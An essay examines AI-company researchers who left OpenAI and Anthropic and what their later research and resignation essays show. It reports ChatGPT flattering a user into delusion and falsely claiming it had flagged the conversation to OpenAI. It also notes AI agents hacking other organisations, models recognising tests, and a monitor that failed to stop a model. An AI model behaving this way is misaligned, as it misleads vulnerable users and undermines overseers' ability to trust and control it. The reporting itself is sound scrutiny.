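Balaji got far more press attention, partly because he appeared in the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI. Hershberger (2024), in *Former OpenAI Staffer Claims AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, mentioned the lawsuit in reporting the story. The coverage was also blunter than Balaji's essay. Gizmodo, in the headline of *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law*, added that OpenAI was "destroying the internet", whereas Balaji had written that the effects on Stack Overflow and Chegg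 were not necessarily bad. This difference was partly his doing, since he had told the Times that chatbots were harming the internet. Carlini's post reached a more specialised audience through sites such as the link blog of Willison (2025), who recommended it the same day and mentioned Carlini's frustration with "friction" in publishing.

A personal site also lasts only as long as somebody maintains it, and its owner can change a page without leaving readers a record. Balaji died in November 2024, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, according to Fortune (2024). His essay is still available, and another website keeps a copy printed that December, which includes the web addresses of his sources. Because he posted the formulas as images, a text-only copy omits them.

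## Research continued after leaving OpenAI: Cunningham, Brundage and Adler

Suchir Balaji published a single essay after leaving OpenAI. The economist Tom Cunningham, the policy researcher Miles Brundage and the safety researcher Steven Adler also left, and have made independent research their job. All three lost access to OpenAI's internal data. Cunningham and Brundage reportedly left in part because they found it hard to publish there. Adler's best-known study concerns a problem that became widely known only after he left.

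### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Four unnamed people told the magazine that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. One was Cunningham, who left in September after concluding it had become difficult to publish high-quality research, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

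In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham reportedly wrote that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company. Wired described the message based on its sources, and Cunningham declined to comment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* strengthened the accusation to a claim that the team was "pretty much functioning as" an advocacy arm.

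Wired obtained a copy of the company's internal reply, a Slack message from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that he was not against discussing hard subjects, but he argued that OpenAI was "not just a research institution". He said that it also puts AI into the world, so people expect it to take responsibility for the results, and that it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. OpenAI said publicly that it had only expanded the scope of the economic research team.

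Kwon has a point, since people will immediately ask a company that predicts mass unemployment from its own product what it plans to do. But economists can measure job losses long before anyone knows how to prevent them, so a rule that every unwelcome finding must come with a solution would delay some findings for years. Kwon did not say that OpenAI had such a rule, and the quoted parts of his message don't show whether any paper was held back. The company's public statement doesn't settle this either, because a team can take on more subjects and still find it harder to publish bad news about one of them.

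The team had also changed managers. Until October 2024 it was part of Brundage's group, which advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It then moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist, who reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Gizmodo describes Lehane as an expert in damage control. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. This reporting line gives the economists a reason to consider how their results will affect OpenAI's image, though one favourable result does not show that unfavourable ones were suppressed.

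### Cunningham's work before and after

At OpenAI, Cunningham coauthored *How People Use ChatGPT* with Chatterji, the Harvard economist David Deming and others. It came out in September 2025, the month Cunningham left. The team used software to classify a large sample of real conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. Their figures were more precise than anyone outside the company could have produced. They found that ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults, and that the share of messages unrelated to work had risen in a year from 53% to more than 70%. Educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use it for work.

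Cunningham then joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. His METR profile lists his subjects as time horizons, benchmark analysis, and mathematical models of AI that improves itself. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers can measure it by giving models a set of tasks, so they need access to the models but not to users' conversations.

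After an AI conference in October 2025, Cunningham (2025) also wrote on his own website that economists had few theories of AI's effects. The main ones were "exposure" indices, which estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, and informal observations, such as that language models do best on short, text-based tasks with checkable answers. He complained that there was no standard way to define what AI systems can do.

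An exposure index shows which jobs AI might affect, but not whether the people in those jobs use it. OpenAI's records can help with that, but Cunningham no longer has access to them. He cannot update the 70% figure, for instance, or find out whether accountants who once asked ChatGPT for advice now give it whole tasks. Outside economists already study payroll records and government surveys, which show whether companies are hiring fewer accountants. But outsiders mostly lack a way to connect changes in employment with detailed records of AI use. That link would be especially useful for determining whether AI caused a fall in hiring or merely coincided with it.

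Any unpublished results from OpenAI's user data are presumably still confidential too. Cunningham's website lists several talks from late 2025, including ones at the Bank of England and Yale, but he could not safely have presented those results there.

### Brundage and the case for outside audits

Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years, during which he had helped write several versions of its publication policy. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was hard for him to publish on everything he considered important. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, but "for me the constraints have become too much."

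He did not name a paper that the company had blocked, and he gave other reasons for leaving: he lacked time for some subjects, wanted to be less biased, and had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. He could not say which reason mattered most. He also recommended OpenAI as a place to work and told colleagues that it had offered to support his next project.

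Other evidence suggested that OpenAI's leadership disliked critical papers. Fortune recalled that Sam Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for coauthoring a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner worked at Georgetown University, so OpenAI could not have stopped the paper through its staff review.

Brundage planned to work on six subjects, including forecasting AI progress, regulation, the economic effects of AI and the control of computing hardware. He expected to lose some information about the latest systems, but thought enough was public to justify urgent action. He also said there was no large gap between what the laboratories had and what anyone could use. The loss of information has mattered, at least for forecasting. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in 2026, the evidence it found most informative was mostly internal, and Anthropic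 redacted it.

Other subjects depend less on confidential information. In March 2025 Brundage disputed OpenAI's account of its cautious 2019 release of GPT-2, which the company had described as the product of an outdated way of thinking about safety. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied on X that publishing the model in stages was entirely consistent with the company's later practice of learning from each deployment. He needed no internal documents because the staged release was public, and his work on it gave readers a reason to take him seriously. A current employee would be unlikely to correct the company so bluntly.

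In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of leading AI companies. He and a large group of coauthors proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allowed, and the highest would be thorough enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. He had described his interest in this problem when he left OpenAI, comparing it to arms control because companies need to prove they are following the rules without exposing secrets that others could misuse.

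An audit would give some outsiders a recognised right to the access Brundage lost, though it would not restore his own. The proposal needs the companies' cooperation or a law that compels it, so it cannot by itself show the public what is happening inside OpenAI today.

### Adler's study of a delusional spiral

Adler worked at OpenAI for four years. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he warned that AI laboratories were racing ahead without robust safety solutions. That October he published an analysis of a conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. The conversation lasted about 300 hours and contained more than a million words. Brooks escaped the delusion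 after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini.

The New York Times had already covered the story. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that Adler got Brooks's permission to study the full transcript. He could therefore analyze the whole conversation without using anything confidential from his former job.

Adler made some of his findings just by reading the conversation. When Brooks realised that his discoveries were worthless, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that people would review the session. ChatGPT could not submit flags, and it could not see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that ChatGPT's claims were so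 convincing that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability after he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

Brooks had also written to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. The replies were mostly generic, and one explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Adler found no sign that support staff had passed the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

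### What the classifiers measured

Adler then used classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT researchers and released publicly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the project's first set of 25. Each classifier uses a language model to check whether a conversation contains a particular sign. Five look for broad signs that a conversation may bear on the user's emotional well-being, and the other twenty look for more specific ones, such as the chatbot using a pet name.

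Adler ran the classifiers on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. They flagged more than 85% of the messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. If the sample was random, the margin of error on the first figure is about five percentage points, which is too small to explain such a high share.

The classifiers are a bigger source of doubt. Their developers expected occasional mistakes and intended the results as descriptive statistics about many users, not precise readings of individual conversations. But scattered mistakes would not change Adler's conclusion much. If the agreement classifier caught every real case but also wrongly flagged 20% of the other messages, an observed share of 85% would mean a true share of about 81%, with false flags adding the other 4 percentage points.

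It would be a bigger problem if the classifier also flagged harmless agreement. A chatbot that helps someone plan a birthday party will probably agree with nearly everything the person says. To learn how unusual 85% is, Adler would have needed the same measurement for ordinary conversations of similar length. OpenAI has such conversations, and its project with MIT had analysed more than three million conversations, but Adler had only one. He had also chosen it because it went badly wrong, so it cannot show how often such spirals happen or whether the classifiers would give many false alarms.

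Adler concluded that anyone at OpenAI using the company's own tools would have seen the warning signs. He told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The transcript supports the claim that nobody intervened effectively, but it cannot show whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on Brooks's messages or what happened to any results. Finding out would require the company's internal records or an employee willing to explain them.

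OpenAI did not dispute the findings in its reply to Nolan. A spokesperson said that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress with advice from mental health experts. ChatGPT now directed users to professional help and encouraged breaks in long sessions. Adler had recommended similar measures, including prompts to start a new chat, and better-staffed support teams. OpenAI had begun making changes before he published, so the changes are not evidence that his study influenced the company.

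### Donated conversations and company records

To overcome the limits of a single transcript, a team at Stanford studied chat logs from 19 people who had experienced harmful spirals. They labeled the 391,562 messages with 28 codes for features such as delusional thinking or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. Fifteen of the 19 expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. Messages about romance or sentience were much more common in longer conversations, which could mean that such talk keeps people chatting or that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

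Even this collection was too small to compare the safety of different models. Futurism reports that most of the logs came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users. People who donate their conversations are also unlikely to be typical, because some of those worst affected may be unwilling or unable to take part.

Researchers at MIT, who also had no privileged access to company data, had chatbots play vulnerable users in simulations based on 18 publicly reported cases. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, admits in MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* that this sounds absurd, but regards it as a first step until better data are available. A simulation can be repeated on several models under the same conditions, which is not possible with donated logs. But nobody knows how closely the simulated users resemble people with delusions.

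OpenAI can count cases across its whole user base. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 people a week. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. Because these signs are so rare, a small detection error could also change the total greatly. Wrongly flagging one healthy user in 2,000 would add about 400,000 false cases. The Stanford team advises caution about any percentage that comes from a language model reading chat logs, which applies to its own figures, Adler's and OpenAI's.

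Adler had warned that companies would be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The New York Times published an opinion article by him the day after OpenAI released its estimate. As a remedy, the Stanford researchers suggested that companies commit to publishing their safety experiments in peer-reviewed venues whatever the outcome. This commitment would be most useful if companies made it before they knew the results.

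### Delay, lost access and independence

Brooks's spiral happened in May 2025, and Adler's analysis appeared five months later. By then OpenAI had replaced the default ChatGPT model that Brooks had used, so the company could describe the problem as one with an older version. Someone at OpenAI with the same tools could have examined the conversation when Brooks first complained. Adler no longer worked there, so publication review didn't cause the delay, but the delay shows how far behind an outsider can be.

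Inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Less than a year after leaving, Adler had to ask OpenAI whether ChatGPT could report its own conversations. He still knew whom to ask and what to be suspicious about, which most outsiders would not, but he had to rely on the company's answer.

Some researchers also join AI companies for the access. One METR researcher took a job at OpenAI to study whether AI was about to start rapidly improving itself, expecting to model this better from inside the company. The day before starting, the researcher posted a collection of opinions online, partly because they might be difficult to express later.

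Independence gives former employees more credibility on some questions. Brundage noted that people tend to dismiss warnings about rapid progress as hype when they come from AI companies, and he hoped to be more persuasive from outside. Adler could publish the support team's replies to Brooks, which embarrassed OpenAI, without asking the company for permission. But neither is neutral, since Brundage's institute campaigns for audits and Adler's newsletter regularly criticises AI companies. Because these interests are visible, readers can allow for them more easily than for changes made in an internal review.

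### Whether they simply chose new subjects

People change subjects when they change jobs, so work published after they leave is not necessarily work their old employer would have refused. This is the most likely explanation for Adler's study of delusions. At OpenAI he had led tests for dangerous capabilities and research on "personhood credentials", ways for people to prove online that they are real without giving up their privacy, according to *Steven Adler*, his profile at the research training programme MATS. Neither had much to do with delusions, and there is no evidence that OpenAI stopped him from studying them. Some of his later writing would have been harder to publish as an employee, such as an essay listed in Roots of Progress' *Steven Adler*, which argues that OpenAI's investigation of its rogue hacking agents "leaves major questions unanswered".

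Brundage's subjects changed less, since he had already published on regulation and computing hardware at OpenAI and continued with related questions at AVERI. The main change was that he could now campaign for policies as well as study them. His complaint about publication review is credible because he made it under his own name and conceded that some review was justified, but it was only part of why he left.

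Cunningham's interests shifted, by his own account. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April 2026, Cunningham (2026) admits that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen and that the results would be "bananas". Someone with that view might well prefer forecasting future AI to counting today's ChatGPT messages, even with full access to them. Losing the data would also have pushed him toward forecasting, so we can't tell from his later work whether the lost data or his new interests mattered more.

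The evidence that OpenAI discouraged unwelcome economic research therefore rests on Wired's four sources and their account of the farewell message. It is weaker than the evidence about Google's 2020 review, because reporters could compare a draft with the published paper in that case, while nobody has yet made public an economics paper that OpenAI refused or softened.

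## Resignation essays of 2026

Four people who left AI companies in 2026 are known mainly for explaining why they left. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X on 9 February. Two days later, Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay about advertising in ChatGPT. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, explained his departure in a series of posts on X on 8 September. David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October.

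There is no evidence that either company refused, delayed or softened research by any of them. They mostly published opinions about their employers, which no company would have issued as its own paper.

| Author | Saw at work | Predicts | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma (Anthropic) | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most | Harm, unless human wisdom grows as fast as human power | No policy, only his own plan to write and perhaps study poetry |
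| Hitzig (OpenAI) | Waning interest in AI's wider problems | OpenAI's promises about ads will erode | Other ways to fund ChatGPT, and outside control over users' data |
| Coxon (Anthropic, earlier OpenAI) | Senior people who privately feared the technology | Superhuman systems that could kill everyone | Researchers should demand different conditions |
| Robinson (OpenAI) | A sprint from launch to launch | Failures that grow as models improve | Safety methods from aviation and nuclear power |

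### What readers could check

Of these essays, Hitzig's relied least on inside knowledge. She had spent two years at OpenAI helping guide safety policy and shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She worried about what OpenAI might do with everything people have confided to ChatGPT, which she called an "archive of human candor". She did not object to advertising itself, because models are expensive to run. OpenAI says it will label ads and will not let them influence answers. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig expects the incentives created by advertising to lead OpenAI to abandon these promises, and that she compared the company's path to Facebook's.

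Readers can judge the comparison for themselves because the ads, the promises and Facebook's history are all public. They can also see whether OpenAI changes its stated policy, though only the company can tell whether an advertiser has influenced an answer. Hitzig's proposals were the most detailed of the four. According to The Decoder, she suggested subsidies from business customers, independent bodies with real power over the use of data, and data cooperatives. Her example of a cooperative was MIDATA in Switzerland, whose members store their health records on an encrypted platform and decide case by case whether researchers may use them. She conceded that none of this would be easy.

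Robinson's essay contained more inside information about the company. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He criticised "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

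Two of his observations are harder to check. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* that Robinson had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague who had practical experience keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. Outsiders could look for such people on OpenAI's staff, but finding one would not prove that Robinson had met them. He also said that after the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model but did not shut it down, and two and a half hours passed before somebody stopped the training run by hand. OpenAI's records would show whether this happened.

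OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The claim about pauses has support, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training while they investigated the summer's incidents. But pausing after something has gone wrong is still trial and error, which was Robinson's complaint. He wanted AI companies to borrow the layered safeguards of nuclear plants and airports and, before building much stronger models, to develop ways of ensuring that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. He had concluded that the pressure to do this would have to come from outside.

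Coxon made claims about what people in the industry believe and about what will happen, and the evidence for the two is very different. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press had expressed fear in private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two colleagues still at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who had criticised Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoder post a year earlier, wrote that more senior employees worry more.

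In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. Coxon was therefore right that many people in the field take the danger seriously, although the decade Hubinger referred to ends years after the one Coxon did. These estimates don't show that the fear is justified. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a measurement, and that other serious researchers put the figure far lower or at effectively zero.

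Coxon also wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". The day after his posts, he told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was criticising the race itself rather than any misconduct he had witnessed. The one observation he described from his daily work was that models recognise tests and reason about them. Other researchers can look for this behaviour in public models.

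Sharma gave readers the least to check. In the letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but gave no example. In a footnote, he said he had written about this in more detail in two internal documents, one on planning for high-risk situations and the other on internal transparency and accountability, which he would have liked to share but couldn't because of his confidentiality agreements. He does not say that he asked Anthropic to release them, so the footnote is evidence of an ordinary confidentiality obligation, not of a refusal to let him publish. Carlini had also left the details of his complaint inside Google, though by choice.

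Sharma's letter and Coxon's interview are compatible, because people can feel pressure without giving in to it. Sharma also had more time to notice compromises, since he spent two years at Anthropic and Coxon spent four months.

### The study Sharma published before leaving

In one line of his letter, Sharma mentions his final project, on how AI assistants could "make us less human". Anthropic had released the resulting paper, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the month before. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked outside the company, but Sharma did not need outside coauthors to publish the paper, and Anthropic promoted it with a long summary of its own.

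The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The team could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could cause such harm. A small Claude model first discarded conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as most coding. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software grouped the results into summaries so that researchers could study patterns of behaviour without reading people's chats.

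| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These shares are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me".

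Users also gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. A company that trains its model to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

The severity ratings are the weakest part of the method. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Claude was also judging conversations with Claude. The researchers published their instructions to the model, so outsiders can apply the same test to other chat logs, but not to Anthropic's. ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the sparse autoencoder study, also accepted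 *Who's in Charge?* for 2026.

Only a company could have done this study. Sharma's team could count cases, which Adler could not do with a single transcript. Sharma's employer also let him publish an unflattering result about its main product.

Anthropic's summary is slightly more favourable to the company than the paper. Both report that, among conversations users had rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The paper adds that the increase was sharpest after May 2025 and coincided with the release of two new Claude models, although the data cannot show that any model caused it. It also reports that a model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred more disempowering ones. The summary omits both points but directs readers to the paper.

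### Reach

Sharma's letter drew about a million views on X, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*. The national press also covered it, including The Independent in *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*. His paper, a study of 1.5 million conversations, was covered by The Decoder, which specialises in AI, and by the Indian site BOOM in *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. There is no count of the paper's readers, but the letter, which contained almost no evidence, apparently reached many more people. Sharma had not expected so much attention. He wrote that he had only wished to say goodbye, and he declined to add anything for the time being.

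Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News. Axios instead reported over 115 million views, which is probably more accurate, since one person can view a post several times. That is roughly a hundred times the figure for Sharma's letter. No comparable numbers exist for the two newspaper and magazine essays. Robinson's essay led to a national radio interview a week later, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

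The effect of Coxon's posts is harder to measure than their reach. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press, so the clearest response from inside the companies came from Hubinger and Marks. Senator Bernie Sanders posted about the matter, and other politicians also took it up. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter* on 15 September that the resignation had brought AI risk into public view. A month later, the newsletter reported that six AI companies had signed an accord at the White House.

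Coxon was only partly responsible for this. Two days before the posts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called it absurd to race ahead whatever the consequences, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He favoured both voluntary restraint and binding rules. Over the summer, both companies had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The posts probably made it easier for politicians to speak about AI risk, but nobody has shown that the posts changed a decision.

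### Why Coxon's posts spread

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that "fear sells" because it is the simplest story and people can't look away from it. As a result, the public heard the most extreme version of the case for AI safety. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He takes seriously the risk that AI will help someone attack critical infrastructure or create a biological weapon, but those dangers got less attention.

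Sharma had also written that the world was in peril but got a hundredth of the views, so fear alone does not explain Coxon's larger audience. Lambert adds that people outside the industry had begun to take AI seriously after the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs, so a resignation that would once have gone unnoticed drew attention. Coxon's message was also much clearer than Sharma's. He named the danger, gave a date and said who was responsible, whereas Sharma wrote about "a whole series of interconnected crises" and ended with a poem.

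Lambert also doubts that AI will soon improve itself as quickly as many people at the leading companies expect, because humans still limit the work in many ways. This objection has weakened since September. In its November assessment, METR found that research at Anthropic was speeding up and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though this does not establish that catastrophe will follow.

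### Questions about Coxon's motives

Some people suspected a political campaign. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote that the story had become "a lot more complicated". The site filed the article under both Bernie Sanders and "AI fearmongering". Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects that he asked safety advocates to spread the word. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert considers the coordination normal media planning, not a mass political campaign, and thinks nobody involved foresaw how far the posts would spread. He also believes that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of employees share his views.

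Money is another possible motive, since frightening claims about a product's power can raise its maker's value. Coxon responded to this in the Axios interview, saying "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company too. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it has no bearing on whether he was right.

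### What the coverage changed

News reports made several of these texts sound more like exposés than they were. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, overstated Sharma's role. He had led the company's Safeguards Research Team, according to Future Humanism (2026), a small website. NDTV also repeated speculation by social media users that Anthropic had compromised safety to release a product quickly, and Particle.news presented the letter as a sign of friction over the company's commercial push. Sharma had mentioned neither product launches nor commerce. The South First noted that he begins as if leaving a place he respects, thanking his colleagues for their kindness and integrity.

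Other outlets were more careful. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Sharma had not said why he was leaving. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted the vague crisis he warned of with the real and imminent problem Hitzig had described. But CNN (2026) opened its report by quoting both as part of one wave of alarm, which made it easy to miss that they had left different companies for different reasons.

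Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline, although he had revealed no secret wrongdoing and said in the same article that he had seen no compromise on safety. Robinson resigned two days after OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, and 华尔街见闻 treated both events as signs of a single collapse inside the company. Bot Mutiny points out that TechCrunch reported Robinson's departure without connecting it to the dismissals.

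Vague resignation essays invite speculation. Readers who learn that a safety researcher left over "pressures" will wonder what those pressures were, and someone else will supply an answer. Sharma's confidentiality agreements kept him from explaining them himself.

### The case for publishing a judgement

Essays like these can still tell the public something that a research paper would not. *Who's in Charge?* measured how often Claude might distort a user's beliefs, but no experiment could show whether Anthropic's managers would accept slower growth to fix the problem. Someone who has watched the managers choose between safety and a launch date can at least give an informed opinion, but current employees have reasons to keep theirs private.

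Robinson is the best example. He formed his judgement that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" over 12 launches. The safety reports he oversaw describe the tests OpenAI ran on each model, but they are unlikely to include an opinion on whether the staff had enough time to think, because the company issued them. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) emphasises that he saw the problem as cultural rather than as a missing rule, and culture is hard for an outside evaluator to observe in a few weeks.

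A former employee's judgement of a company deserves more trust when it includes details the company could deny. Robinson gave such a detail with the two and a half hours, and Hitzig made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Coxon's strongest support came from colleagues who agreed with him while they still worked at Anthropic. Sharma asked readers to take his word, and those who did not already know him had little reason to draw any conclusion about Anthropic from it.
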